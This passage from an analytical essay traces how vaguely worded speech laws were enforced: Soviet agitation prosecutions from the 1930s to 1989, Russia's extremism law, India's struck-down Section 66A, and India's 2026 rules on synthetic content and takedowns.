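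Vyshinsky is better known for prosecuting the show trials of the same period, and he had no wish to protect free speech. That makes his examples all the more damaging to the courts. They included these:

- A. B. Mezintsev, a candidate member of the Communist Party, got ten years. He had said that the rural cooperatives worked badly, and he had proposed at a farm meeting to sell 200 centners of grain (20 tonnes) instead of 500. The meeting had adopted his proposal.
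- A farmer named Vedentsev asked at a meeting whether grain procurement was voluntary. When an official told him that it was compulsory, he asked why anyone had summoned the farmers to discuss it, and left. He had also criticised the farm's chairman, and he got three years.
- A man named Meshkov got three years for saying that a state loan was voluntary and that he would subscribe 100 roubles instead of 150, and for a remark about lawlessness.
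- Three assistant engineers, all party members, were discussing a coming exchange of party documents in class when they asked the instructor whether they could check that members of the Central Committee and the government had themselves passed verification. The police held them for more than four months before prosecutors closed the case.

People also used the clause against personal enemies. A platoon commander named Romantsov went before a military tribunal for supposedly approving of Kirov's murder, but the main witness admitted that she had made up the story at the request of his neighbour.

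Several of these defendants had taken part in procedures the state had set up, such as farm meetings and voluntary loans. None of the remarks Vyshinsky reported called on anyone to weaken Soviet power, with the possible exception of calls to sell the state less grain. He also noted that 63.6% of those convicted in the Russian republic during three quarters of 1935 were working people, whom the Soviet state claimed to represent. If the stated target was class enemies and their foreign backers, the clause had by then spread well beyond them, as the country's chief prosecutor was telling Stalin.

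Vyshinsky and Krylenko wanted to narrow the clause according to who was speaking. Vyshinsky asked for more protection for workers and, in the same sentence, for a tougher struggle against agitation by "class-hostile elements". Under his approach, a comic song might be a crime if a former landowner sang it but not if a lathe operator did. This would have helped many people, but it would also have given investigators another vague category to argue over, since somebody had to decide who was class-hostile.

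Stalin's leadership never adopted a special resolution on agitation, according to Khlevniuk, but enforcement eased somewhat. NKVD arrests for agitation fell from 43,686 in 1935 to 32,110 in 1936. Convictions did not fall, perhaps because the courts entered 1936 with a large backlog. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) puts agitation at 71.9% of the political cases before Russian courts in the first half of 1936. Vyshinsky had put it at 87.2% for February alone, so the share had probably dropped by summer.

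In 1936 the Supreme Court's special collegium reviewed on appeal the sentences of 13,308 people convicted under the clause. It annulled the verdicts of 1,178 and closed the cases of another 500, together 12.6% of those reviewed, up from 7.4% the year before. The share of cases it closed fell from 4.7% in the first half of 1936 to 2.4% in the second. (Shkarevsky's text gives 3.7% for the first half, but the counts in his table yield 4.7%.) Soviet officials attributed this drop to the April directive, reasoning that lower courts were sending up fewer baseless convictions. The same drop could have occurred if the reviewing judges had become more cautious about closing cases.

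Review did little to correct improper verdicts. It overturned a far smaller share than the 30–35% that Vyshinsky had called improper, though the 800 cases behind his figure included military and railway cases and may not have been typical. Review was also slow. The teacher in Gorky went to prison eight months after the directive that should have protected him.

By 3 January 1937 Vyshinsky had the opposite complaint. In a report to Molotov, he accused special collegiums of "gross political errors" for acquitting class enemies. He cited a man who, according to a witness, had repeatedly said that he would gladly strangle Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest associates, and would kill those who had destroyed people like him, "even Stalin himself". A Moscow court had acquitted the man, but he got four years after a prosecutor protested. Vyshinsky had not strictly reversed himself, since threats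 to kill are far more serious than remarks about grain.

### Quotas and panels, 1937–1938

The secret police had never entirely stopped sentencing people for what they said. The NKVD's Special Council decided cases without seeing the accused or the witnesses. Genrikh Yagoda, then head of the NKVD, reported that it had sentenced 9,993 people in 1935 for counter-revolutionary agitation and slander. In February 1936 Vyshinsky proposed sending most such cases to the courts, where judges would at least have to question the defendant. Yagoda objected that trials would turn the courts into "a podium for spreading counterrevolutionary slander". Vyshinsky replied that the special collegiums already met behind closed doors and that "those are our courts".

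Yagoda lost his post that September, but his removal did not strengthen the courts. In the summer of 1937 his successor, Nikolai Yezhov, launched "mass operations" against former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), criminals and "anti-Soviet elements". Three-member panels called troikas decided the cases. Getty and colleagues report that the secret orders set numbers in advance, with 72,950 executions and 186,500 imprisonments planned within four months. Regional officials needed Moscow's permission to exceed them.

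The orders listed kinds of people, whether or not they had committed any particular offence at the time. An NKVD officer with a quota therefore needed names rather than a broader reading of "agitation", and he could get confessions through torture. In Ashkhabad, the capital of Turkmenistan, the police arrested all 45 Greek residents as members of an "insurrectionary organisation". At a marketplace in the same republic, they seized more than 1,200 "counter-revolutionaries" in about five months, and a beard was enough to make a man a suspected mullah. Elsewhere, a panel sentenced a peasant to ten years, but executioners shot him because his papers had slipped in among those of people condemned to death.

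The archival totals show how small a part the courts played. The following figures cover all cases that the secret police investigated, including some non-political ones:

| Convictions in secret-police cases | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and military tribunals | 114,383 | 84,754 | 95,057 |
| Special Council | 18,969 | 17,911 | 45,768 |
| Troikas | 141,318 | 688,000 | 413,433 |

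Over 1937 and 1938 the courts convicted about 180,000 people, 45,060 of them in special collegiums, and the panels convicted about 1,165,000. Executions in these cases rose from 1,118 in 1936 to 353,074 in 1937, and there were 328,618 in 1938. Convictions by courts fell in 1937. The troikas of 1936 were a different and milder institution. They mostly removed petty criminals and people without proper papers from the cities, and could imprison them for at most five years.

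A police official compiled these totals in 1953, and they have gaps. Khlevniuk treats the totals for 1937 and 1938 as a minimum. Getty and colleagues point out that the round number of 688,000 also looks like an estimate.

Courts also changed how they classified crimes. Solomon cites a record from the Smolensk archive in which a panel reviewed 883 ordinary criminal cases in September and October 1937 and relabelled 105 of them as political. *"Counter-revolutionary crimes" (1935–1937)* (2015) reports that in Altai, in western Siberia, a typical sentence cited more clauses of Article 58 as the mass operations approached, and the shares for armed rebellion, espionage, disruption of industry and organised groups all rose. These charges are much less vague than "agitation". An investigator had to invent facts to convict a farmer of espionage, whereas in 1935 he could often take a real remark and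 label it agitation.

A new law on the courts ended the special collegiums in August 1938. In November the Central Committee abolished the troikas and blamed the terror on enemies who had got into the police and the prosecution service. Convictions under the agitation clause totaled 24,720 in 1939 and 18,371 in 1940.

### How much did the wording explain?

Vague wording cannot explain the timing of all this, because the clause stayed the same while enforcement swung wildly. Khlevniuk considers arrests the most reliable part of the secret police's statistics, and they run as follows:

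| Year | Arrests for counter-revolutionary crimes | Of these, for agitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 343,734 | 100,963 (29%) |
| 1932 | 195,540 | 23,484 (12%) |
| 1933 | 283,029 | 32,370 (11%) |
| 1934 | 90,417 | 16,788 (19%) |
| 1935 | 108,935 | 43,686 (40%) |
| 1936 | 91,127 | 32,110 (35%) |
| 1937 | 779,056 | 234,301 (30%) |
| 1938 | 593,326 | 57,366 (10%) |

Agitation arrests fell by five-sixths between 1931 and 1934, then rose fourteenfold by 1937. The clause's wording did not change during these years, so it cannot by itself explain the fall or the rise. In 1938, one of the two worst years of the terror, only about a tenth of political arrests were for agitation, so the police did not need the charge to fill the camps.

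Historians differ on what drove the numbers. Shkarevsky describes "campaign justice", in which the authorities steered the courts through directives and inspections, and judges read the law more broadly or narrowly as the campaign required. This account fits 1935 and 1936 well, when courts applied the same wording first more harshly and then more mildly.

Getty and colleagues call the law on agitation "more than vague" and note that its loose use worried senior officials. For 1937 and 1938, they stress confusion at the top and local zeal, noting that the troikas convicted far more people than the original orders provided for. But this does not show that local officials acted against Moscow's wishes, since Moscow could authorise higher numbers. The troikas' totals may also include people from other operations.

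Shearer had earlier explained the mass operations as a reaction to social disorder. In *Social disorder, mass repression, and the NKVD during the 1930s* (2001), he puts more weight on the leadership's fear of war, arguing that leaders thought they had largely overcome the disorder by the late 1930s and struck in advance at groups they expected to rebel if an enemy invaded. Khlevniuk likewise points to fear of a "fifth column" of people inside the country who would help an invader. On either view, the leadership decided to launch the mass operations, and the wording of Article 58 had almost no influence on that decision.

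The wording of the agitation clause mattered most in 1935 and 1936, when investigators still needed a charge that a court would accept. Under the clause, they could use almost any sour remark that an informer had reported. In Vyshinsky's review, about a third of the cases went beyond what even he would defend, which gives a rough idea of the scale. An independent judge would surely have put the proportion much higher.

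Tighter drafting might not have saved Mezintsev or the teacher. The clause already had one fairly clear limit, since it required a call to do something. The judges who acquitted people, as Shkarevsky quotes them, talked about the speaker's mood, the private setting or the grudges of witnesses, while Krylenko and Vyshinsky talked about the speaker's class and past. Hardly anyone on either side seems to have asked whether the accused had called for anything.

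## Narrower speech laws after Stalin, 1958–1989

By 1956, three years after Stalin's death, some Soviet prosecutors were dropping agitation cases because the remarks contained no call to overthrow, undermine or weaken Soviet power. On 30 December 1956 the country's chief prosecutor, Roman Rudenko, told them in a secret instruction that this was wrong. Elena Papovyan (1996) quotes the instruction in *Korni travy*, a collection of archival studies by young historians. Rudenko reasoned that enemies very rarely call openly for the end of Soviet power, since no Soviet citizen would support them. The absence of a call therefore did not count in a defendant's favour, and the requirement of a call, the one fairly clear limit in Article 58-10, stopped working without any change to the article's text.

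### The peak of 1957

Rudenko was following instructions in a secret letter that the party's Central Committee had issued earlier that month, after the uprising in Hungary. Soviet courts convicted 79 people under the agitation clause in the first half of 1956, 768 in the first half of 1957, and 1,028 in the second half of 1957. These numbers were much smaller than in 1937, but political convictions never reached the 1957 level again.

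The instructions gave examples of what to prosecute, and Papovyan thinks local officials relied heavily on these examples because the general directives were so unclear. One example was a fortune-teller who had predicted a war in which the Americans would defeat the communists. When the USSR Supreme Court reviewed the campaign, it found that spoken remarks accounted for 57% of convictions under Article 58, and that 37% of those convicted had committed only a single act, such as shouting in a police station. Some prisoners wrote slogans like "Long live America!" and handed them to the camp administration so that a political charge would get them moved away from criminals who threatened them.

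*Trials of Former Years* (1977), published in the Soviet dissidents' underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, reproduces part of an April 1957 verdict against Alexei Tikhy, the head of teaching at a school for young workers in eastern Ukraine. Tikhy had told colleagues that Soviet schools had reached a dead end and that the country was not building communism. The court wrote that he had "a hostile attitude to the existing system". The quoted remarks do not call for any action.

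The campaign began and ended through internal papers. In spring 1958 the Supreme Court's staff finished their review, which recommended separating counter-revolutionary intent from ordinary grumbling. The court sent the material to the republics' supreme courts but never issued the recommendation as a formal ruling. Convictions fell in the second half of the year. The head of investigations in Moscow for the KGB, the successor to the NKVD, said that some cases his office had downgraded to hooliganism in 1958 were no different from 1957 cases that Russia's Supreme Court had upheld. All this happened before the legislature changed the wording of the agitation clause on 25 December 1958.

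### What the reform changed

That day the legislature passed fourteen laws on criminal justice, which the Russian republic worked into a new criminal code in 1960. One of them abolished the analogy principle, so courts could punish only a dangerous act "specified by the criminal statute". Grzybowski (1960), in *Main Trends in the Soviet Reform of Criminal Law*, treats this as the central reform but warns that loosely defined crimes can have much the same effect as analogy. He was probably right about speech, because prosecutors could apply the agitation clause even to a fortune-teller and so had little need for analogy.

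The agitation clause itself became Article 70, which required a purpose of "subverting or weakening the Soviet regime". In 1966 the Russian republic added Article 190-1, on fabrications that defame the Soviet system. The following comparison uses the texts in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Article 70* and *Dissemination of Fabrications Known to Be False*, its page on the newer offence:

| | Article 58-10 (1927) | Article 70 (1958–1960) | Article 190-1 (1966) |
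|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Purpose | Not stated | To subvert or weaken Soviet power, or to commit certain grave state crimes | Not required |
| Falsity | Irrelevant | Required only for "slanderous fabrications" | Required, and the speaker must know |
| Repetition | Not required | Not required | Spoken statements must be "systematic" |
| Possessing literature | Covered | Covered, if for the same purpose | Not covered |
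| Lightest penalty | Six months in prison | Six months in prison, or exile | A fine |
| Heaviest penalty | Death, in aggravated cases | Seven years plus five of exile; ten years for repeat offenders or in wartime | Three years |

Article 70 was narrower than its predecessor in that it required a purpose and removed the death penalty. But it was wider in that it no longer required a call to action, which Rudenko had told prosecutors not to insist on, and it added slander of the Soviet system, which had been common in the 1957 cases. To some extent, then, the reform wrote the campaign's broad reading into law.

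Under 58-10, the farmer who forecast hunger because of his grain quota can at least answer that he did not call for anything. Article 70 removes that defence, and he has to hope the court believes he wanted a fairer quota and did not mean to weaken the state. Grzybowski singles out "weakening" as a word that leaves the required intent largely undefined. Under Article 190-1, the farmer's purpose does not matter. The prosecutor has to show that the forecast is false and that the farmer knows this and keeps repeating it.

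Even so, the purpose requirement seems to have hindered some prosecutions. According to KHPG's *Article 187-1 of the UkrSSR Criminal Code*, which describes the Ukrainian version of 190-1, investigators usually found it somewhat difficult to prove an aim of undermining Soviet power, and the new article made their work easier. KHPG adds that Article 70's Ukrainian counterpart was then reserved for the cases the KGB considered most dangerous. The state responded to the difficulty by writing a second offence without the purpose requirement, which is perhaps the best evidence that the tighter wording constrained anyone.

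### Proving that a speaker knew he was lying

As written, the requirement that a statement be "knowingly false" fully protects a sincere critic. The trial of Boris Kochubievsky in Kiev in May 1969, under the Ukrainian version of Article 190-1, shows how one court handled that requirement. *Boris Kochubievsky Trial, May 1969* (1969), from A Chronicle of Current Events, is an indignant dissident account, but it reports the arguments in detail.

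Kochubievsky had spoken about the position of Jews in the Soviet Union. One episode was at Baby Yar, the ravine outside Kiev where German forces had massacred Jews in 1941, and another was at a lecture on Israeli "aggression" during the war of 1967. According to *The Kochubievsky case, February 1968* (2024), also from A Chronicle of Current Events, a leading witness was a stranger who had come up to him at Baby Yar and provoked an argument. The court at first sent the case back for more investigation because it lacked evidence that he had intended to spread his views, so the court was checking whether the elements of the offence were met.

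At his trial, Kochubievsky argued that his statements were true, and that if any were not, he had believed them when he made them. The prosecutor answered that Kochubievsky had a higher education, had passed postgraduate examinations in philosophy and knew the Soviet constitution, and therefore "could not fail to know" that the things he described were impossible in the Soviet Union. The verdict repeated this argument almost word for word as proof of deliberate falsehood.

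The argument assumes that the official description of the country is true and that an educated defendant must have known it was. On that reasoning, a court would convict any educated person who contradicted the constitution's account of Soviet life, whatever he had seen for himself. The court also did not need to investigate the facts. At one point the judge or the prosecutor (nobody present could remember which) acknowledged that Ukraine had no Jewish schools, newspapers or theatres, and said this was because Jews there lived too far apart. Kochubievsky replied that Canada's smaller Ukrainian population had all three.

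The judges dismissed five defence witnesses because they were his friends and shared his "Zionist views". They gave him three years in a labour camp, the maximum. One trial does not show how courts usually reasoned, but Ukraine's Supreme Court upheld the sentence on appeal in June.

### Did convictions fall?

The following series comes from declassified court and prosecution records. Its 1958 figure matches one the KGB later gave for the Soviet Union, so the series probably covers the whole country.

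| Period | Agitation (58-10, then Article 70) | Article 190-1 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1,964 | – | 1,964 |
| 1958 | 1,416 | – | 1,416 |
| 1961–65 | 1,072 | – | 214 |
| 1966–70 | 295 | 384 | 136 |
| 1971–75 | 276 | 527 | 161 |
| 1976–80 | 62 | 285 | 69 |
| 1981–85 | 150 | 390 | 108 |
| 1986–87 | 11 | 17 | 14 |

Convictions fell after the reform, but they had already begun to fall under the old law, and sentences had become lighter too. In 1952, only 0.3% of those imprisoned for agitation got terms of up to five years. In 1957, at the height of the campaign, 51.8% did under the same clause. The new code added a maximum sentence that a later campaign could not raise without changing the law.

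The KGB's own figures make the effect of Article 190-1 look less benign. In October 1975, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told the party leadership that convictions for agitation had fallen by almost two-thirds, from 2,103 in 1959–66 to 729 in 1967–74. The KGB's *Some Results of the Preventative-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs* (1975) gives these figures, which evidently leave out Article 190-1. Two months later, the KGB's *Committee for State Security Report on Anti-Soviet Propaganda and Anti-Socialist Elements* (1975) reported that 1,583 people had been sentenced under Articles 70 and 190-1 in 1967–75, or about 176 a year. The annual average had been about 125 in 1963–66, when nearly all such sentences were under Article 70.

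So the milder offence seems to have replaced some prosecutions under Article 70 and brought in people whom the state would otherwise have left alone. The counts come from different reports and do not match perfectly, and the growth of the dissident movement in the late 1960s could also explain part of the rise.

### Warnings in place of trials

For every person it put on trial, the KGB called in many more, told them that their behaviour was unacceptable and let them go. Officials called this "prophylaxis". The practice was older than the reform. During the 1957 campaign, investigators went back and prosecuted people who had behaved well since being warned, and the head of the Supreme Court complained about it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said at the party congress of early 1959 that prevention was the main thing.

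According to Andropov's report of October 1975, 121,406 people received such warnings between 1967 and 1974. Of these, 70,016 had expressed "politically harmful views", which is 96 people for every one of the 729 convictions for agitation. About 22,000 people were warned in front of workplace meetings, comrades' courts and similar gatherings. Only 150 of the people warned, about one in 800, were later prosecuted. Andropov presented this as successful prevention, but it is equally possible that most of the people warned would never have done anything a court could punish.

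The rules behind this system fell far short of the legality test. A 1972 decree created a formal "official warning", but the leadership never published the decree, and the KGB issued only 981 such warnings in 1973–74. The other conversations were not based on any stated offence, so nobody could look up which views were "harmful" or appeal against a summons. *Chernyaev diary (3 January 1976)*, the private record of party official Anatoly Chernyaev, shows that he was struck by the KGB's figures on warnings but read the memo he had seen mainly as a justification for continuing to jail dissidents.

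The authorities could use other measures instead of a speech charge. A Chronicle of Current Events' *RSFSR Criminal Code (1960)* lists articles that the bulletin's compilers often encountered in dissidents' cases, including those on hooliganism, "leading a parasitic way of life" and compulsory psychiatric treatment. Khrushchev had suggested in *Pravda* in May 1959 that people who opposed communism were evidently not in a normal mental state.

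Control after Stalin therefore became much less brutal but, for the mildest forms of dissent, probably no narrower. An unpleasant hour with a KGB officer was far less severe than the ten years in a camp that a person could receive in the 1930s. But conviction figures do not measure how freely people could talk, because they leave out warnings. The KGB kept no central count of warnings before 1967, so nobody can say whether they became more common as trials declined.

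### Foreign money, and repeal

In early 1984 lawmakers openly widened Article 70 by amending it. A person who carried on anti-Soviet agitation with money or other material help from foreign organisations, or from people acting for them, now faced three to ten years, the range previously reserved for repeat offenders and wartime. The same speech could carry at most seven years without such support. Lenin had also linked domestic critics to foreign paymasters in 1922, but the 1984 clause applied only where the foreign support actually existed.

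Enforcement collapsed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985. Courts convicted only 28 people under the two articles in 1986 and 1987 combined, though both were still in force. In April 1989 lawmakers dropped the words "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" from Article 70 and rewrote it to cover public calls to overthrow the system, linking the offense more explicitly to violence. KHPG dates the repeal of Ukraine's version of Article 190-1 to the same month, and in 1991 Ukraine cleared everyone convicted under it.

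As in the 1930s, the number of trials depended more on what the leadership wanted than on the wording of the law. Both large falls in convictions came before the wording changed. The wording had more effect after an arrest, because courts could give at most three years under Article 190-1. Repeal also mattered because it left the next government without an existing charge to use.

### Russia's extremism law

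Russia reintroduced a broad category in July 2002, when it adopted a law on countering extremist activity. Officials presented the law largely as a response to neo-Nazi gangs and other violent groups. Its definition of extremism included inciting "social discord", at first only in connection with violence or calls to violence, but parliament removed that condition in 2007. Courts then applied the law to groups far from the stated target. The Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisations in 2017, and a Moscow court banned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny's network in 2021. In November 2023 the Supreme Court declared an "international LGBT movement" extremist, although no organisation of that name existed.

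Parliament has also narrowed the law. At the end of 2018 it changed a first offence of inciting hatred from a crime to an administrative violation, and criminal convictions dropped sharply. But in March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it created a separate crime of spreading knowingly false information about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the gravest cases. Article 190-1 also used the phrase "knowingly false", but the new maximum sentence is five times as long. Since September 2025 the authorities have also been able to fine people for deliberately searching online for material on the official extremist list. Such offences returned despite the 1989 repeal, but much of that return came from parliament passing new laws and amendments rather than from courts interpreting old ones more broadly.

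## India's Section 66A, a vague online-speech ban reviewed by a court

Soviet courts could not strike down the agitation clause, but India's Supreme Court could strike down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which made it a crime to send offensive messages online. The court declared the whole section void on 24 March 2015, though police kept arresting people under it for years.

### The text and the arrests

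Parliament passed the section in 2008, and it came into force the following year. It carried up to three years in prison and covered three kinds of message sent by computer or phone:

- anything "grossly offensive" or of "menacing character"
- information that the sender knew to be false and sent persistently to cause "annoyance", "inconvenience", danger, insult, hatred or the like
- emails meant to annoy or inconvenience the recipient, or to mislead him about where they came from

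The email clause looks like a rule against spam and phishing. The clause on false information applied only to people who knew the information was false and kept sending it. The clause on offensive messages had neither limit, so a single true sentence could be a crime if someone in authority found it offensive enough.

According to PRS Legislative Research's *A background to Section 66A of the IT Act 2000*, the section's stated purpose was to deal with cyber crime as technology spread. The bill's statement of reasons was a little wider and listed offensive messages alongside phishing, identity theft and video voyeurism. Police went on to use the section against a remark about a politician's death, which hardly anyone reading that list would have expected.

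In November 2012, Mumbai shut down after the death of Bal Thackeray, founder of the Hindu nationalist party Shiv Sena. The police arrested a woman in the surrounding state of Maharashtra who had posted about the shutdown on Facebook, and a friend who had liked the post (Supreme Court Observer, *Section 66A*). McCully's *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015) counts ten cases that had come to light before the Supreme Court's judgment. Many were arrests of people who had criticised politicians on social media.

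These arrests went well beyond cyber crime, but they are weak evidence that the interpretation of Section 66A expanded over time. Complaints under the section began in 2009, and nothing suggests that police or courts first read "grossly offensive" narrowly and later broadened their reading. The phrase was vague enough from the start to cover a Facebook post, and officers used it when a powerful person's supporters were angry.

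The central government responded with a 2013 advisory telling police to get a senior officer's approval before arresting anyone under the section. The requirement may have prevented some foolish arrests, but it gave officers no clearer definition of "annoyance."

### Why the Court struck it down

The Mumbai arrests led a law student, Shreya Singhal, to petition the Supreme Court, and civil-liberties groups joined her. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* the Court objected that every expression in the section was "nebulous in meaning", because what annoys one person may not annoy another. The Court drew partly on *Grayned*, the American case about the school demonstration in Rockford.

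The Court also had evidence that judges could not apply such words consistently. In one English case, lower courts found that a man's racist phone messages were not grossly offensive, but the House of Lords held that they were. In another, one court convicted a man of sending a menacing message after he joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport, and a higher court cleared him. The Court reasoned that if "judicially trained minds" could reach opposite conclusions on the same facts, there was no "manageable standard" by which anyone could know whether he had committed the offence. *Section 66A and other legal zombies* (Sekhri and Gupta, 2018) reproduces the passage. This reasoning applies the legality test to a criminal law, using the courts' own disagreements as proof. It is a good argument, but it may also count against words like "reasonable" and "negligent", which judges disagree about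 too and nobody proposes to abolish.

The section was also overbroad. India's constitution allows limits on speech only for listed purposes, such as public order and preventing incitement to an offence, and preventing annoyance is not one of them. The Court held that people may discuss and even advocate an unpopular cause, and that the state may restrict speech only when it amounts to incitement. The Soviet agitation clause required a call to action, which was a somewhat similar limit, but Soviet courts mostly ignored it.

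The government's lawyer promised that officials would not misuse the section. The Court answered that such a promise, "even if carried out faithfully would not bind any successor Government", and that it had to judge the law without reference to how well anyone might administer it. The government had already changed since the 2013 advisory, which was issued under a government led by the Congress party. By the time of the judgment, the rival Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was in office, and its minister welcomed the ruling.

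The Court upheld Section 69A of the same act, which lets the government block online content. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, explains that it did so because the section confined blocking to narrow constitutional grounds, such as sovereignty and public order, and included procedural safeguards. Officials had to give written reasons and offer the people whose speech they wanted to block a chance to be heard. Section 69A does not let an official block a post just because it is annoying, though annoyance alone could be enough for a case under Section 66A.

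### How a void law stayed in use

The ruling voided the section from the day Parliament enacted it. Pending prosecutions under it should have ended, and anyone held only on that charge should have been released.

Nobody knows how many people the police charged under Section 66A after March 2015. The National Crime Records Bureau, which collects police figures, reported widespread arrests in 2015, then said a data-processing error had made the numbers wrong, and then stopped publishing figures for the section. The same error may have inflated its earlier total of roughly 2,000 arrests in 2014, which seems to have mixed Section 66A with Section 66, the adjacent hacking offence.

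Sekhri and Gupta searched two legal databases and found 45 cases in one for January to September 2018, and 21 in the other for the three and a half years after the ruling. They think the true number was higher, because the databases mostly hold High Court orders and miss most trial courts. Not all of these cases were left over from before the ruling. In seven of the nine most recent cases on their list, police registered the complaint in 2017 or 2018. But three of the nine were mainly about rape or other sexual offences, with Section 66A as an extra charge, so not every case was about a political post.

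Some police continued to use Section 66A after the court struck it down. Zakir Ali Tyagi, an 18-year-old, spent 42 days in jail in 2017 over a Facebook comment. A court had declared the River Ganges a living entity, and he asked whether anyone would bring criminal charges if a person drowned in it. The police first charged him under Section 66A, then replaced that charge with a hacking offence, which did not fit a Facebook comment, and added sedition after he got bail. Human Rights Watch (2016) describes a case in which police charged a man under pressure from angry protestors, months after the ruling. "We don't know how to proceed," an officer told a newspaper, saying that the police had learned only later that the section was void.

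Sekhri and Gupta found that India had no system for telling officials about such a ruling:

- Striking down a section does not delete it. Parliament has to amend the act, and in 2018 the official online text still contained Section 66A. Commercial publishers copied that text, often with only a footnote about the ruling.
- The official gazette, through which officials learn of new laws, had no section for court decisions.
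- The government had written to every state's police chief about the section in 2013, while it was defending the law in court. The two researchers found no similar letter after it lost.
- Delhi's High Court had no rule for passing Supreme Court decisions down to trial judges.

A defendant therefore depended on a lawyer who knew about the ruling and raised it. In Kerala, the same High Court judge quashed some Section 66A cases based on *Shreya Singhal* and handled others without mentioning it.

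Even a clearly written law can stay in use after a court strikes it down. In the early 1980s the Supreme Court struck down a section of the penal code that imposed a mandatory death sentence on anyone who committed murder while serving a life sentence. In 2012 a trial court in Rajasthan still used that section to sentence a man to death, and the High Court caught the error. Section 66A did much more damage after it was struck down, probably because it was vague. Police had seldom needed the murder rule, but Section 66A fitted almost any complaint about online content. Sekhri and Gupta suspect that officers kept using it out of "familiar comfort".

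Courts and states had less excuse for not knowing about the judgment after February 2019, when the Supreme Court told the High Courts to pass copies to district courts and told the central government to send copies to the states. Yet 745 cases were still pending in 11 states when the Court returned to the matter in 2022, according to IAS Score's *No more prosecutions under Section 66A of IT Act* (2022), though some may have been older than the ruling. In *Peoples Union for Civil Liberties versus Union of India* (2022), the Court found that citizens were "still facing prosecution". On 12 October it removed every reference to Section 66A from pending cases, told police chiefs to stop their forces from registering new ones, and required anyone who prints the section to tell readers that it is unconstitutional. Charges under other laws could continue, and the order set no penalty for officers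 who disobeyed.

That exception for other charges matters because police may have charged the same conduct under other sections, in which case the ruling narrowed the law more than it reduced policing. As Section 66A disappeared from the national statistics, recorded use of Section 66 and of Section 67, on online obscenity, rose. Sekhri and Gupta do not conclude that these sections replaced 66A, because internet use was also growing quickly.

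### The synthetic-content rules of 2026

On 10 February 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended its rules for online platforms to "synthetically generated information", with effect from 20 February. According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, the definition covers only audio, visual or audiovisual content that somebody created or altered by computer, that appears "real, authentic or true", and that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing.

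This definition covers a lifelike fake video of a minister taking a bribe, and a lifelike parody if viewers are likely to be fooled, but not an AI-drawn cartoon of him. It does not cover written text either, although the junior minister Jitin Prasada included synthetic text among the threats when he described the rules to parliament, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

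The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva warns in *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* that the definition depends on what a reasonable person would perceive, which introduces subjectivity and may be hard to apply at scale. The concern is fair, but "likely to fool people" is a much firmer standard than "annoying", because a court can examine the video and how viewers reacted to reach a defensible answer.

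Most content that meets the definition is legal but must be labelled. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content prominently. The ministry narrowed the rules during drafting. The October 2025 draft, reproduced in Courtbook's *India's New IT Rules 2025* (2025), would have required the label to cover at least ten percent of an image. The final rules dropped that figure and exempt routine editing such as colour correction.

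Some synthetic content is forbidden outright, including sexual images of children, forged documents, deceptive depictions of real people and "obscene" material. The word "obscene" is about as vague as anything in Section 66A. Obscene material is also the subject of Section 67, which may now be used for some of the cases that Section 66A once covered.

The larger worry concerns the takedown deadlines, which apply to all content, whether or not AI made it, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) points out:

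| What the platform receives | Deadline before | Deadline from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A two-hour deadline for removing a fake nude is reasonable because the harm grows with every copy, but a three-hour deadline is much harder to defend when an official sends a notice about a political post. Sinha writes that since 2023, central and state agencies, including police officers, have been able to send such notices about anything they consider unlawful under any Indian statute. The vagueness of India's other speech laws therefore carries over to this rule, and moderators have three hours to decide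 whether the officer is right.

The legal incentives all favour removal. A platform can lose its immunity for what users post if it ignores a valid notice, but keeps it when it removes content in compliance with the rules, even if the post was lawful. One would expect this arrangement to lead to anticipatory expansion, however precisely the rules define a deepfake.

The same amendments changed Rule 4(4), under which large platforms had only to "endeavour" to use automated tools. Platforms must now use such tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material already removed after an official notice. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, against 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated matching of identical copies rather than to formal orders. Official figures partly support this explanation, since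 agencies sent platforms of all kinds about 298,000 web addresses between March and July, far too few to account for millions of restrictions one by one.

"Exactly identical" is very clear legal wording, but the same photograph can appear in completely different posts. That might explain why, between late September and late November, Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that featured Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. A deepfake rule has no obvious bearing on a birthday greeting. The list of posts comes from a petition by the youth wing of Gandhi's party, which has a strong incentive to present the blocking as political. But Instagram also restricted a political cartoonist's account and took down reports on Supreme Court hearings by the legal news site LiveLaw, and Meta later restored some of the youth wing's posts.

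The 2026 rules define synthetic content largely without the vagueness that led the Court to strike down Section 66A, but their takedown system partly repeats it. That system has expanded mostly because ministers openly amended the text of the rules, outside the procedure whose safeguards had persuaded the Court to uphold Section 69A.

LiveLaw and the youth wing have each challenged Rule 4(4) in the Delhi High Court. The youth wing's petition disputes the rule's constitutional validity (Thapliyal, *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking*, 2026). Meta replied on 3 December that the youth wing should first have gone to Meta's grievance officer (Hindustan Times, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, 2026). The next hearing is on 18 January 2027.

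## China's content rules for generative AI

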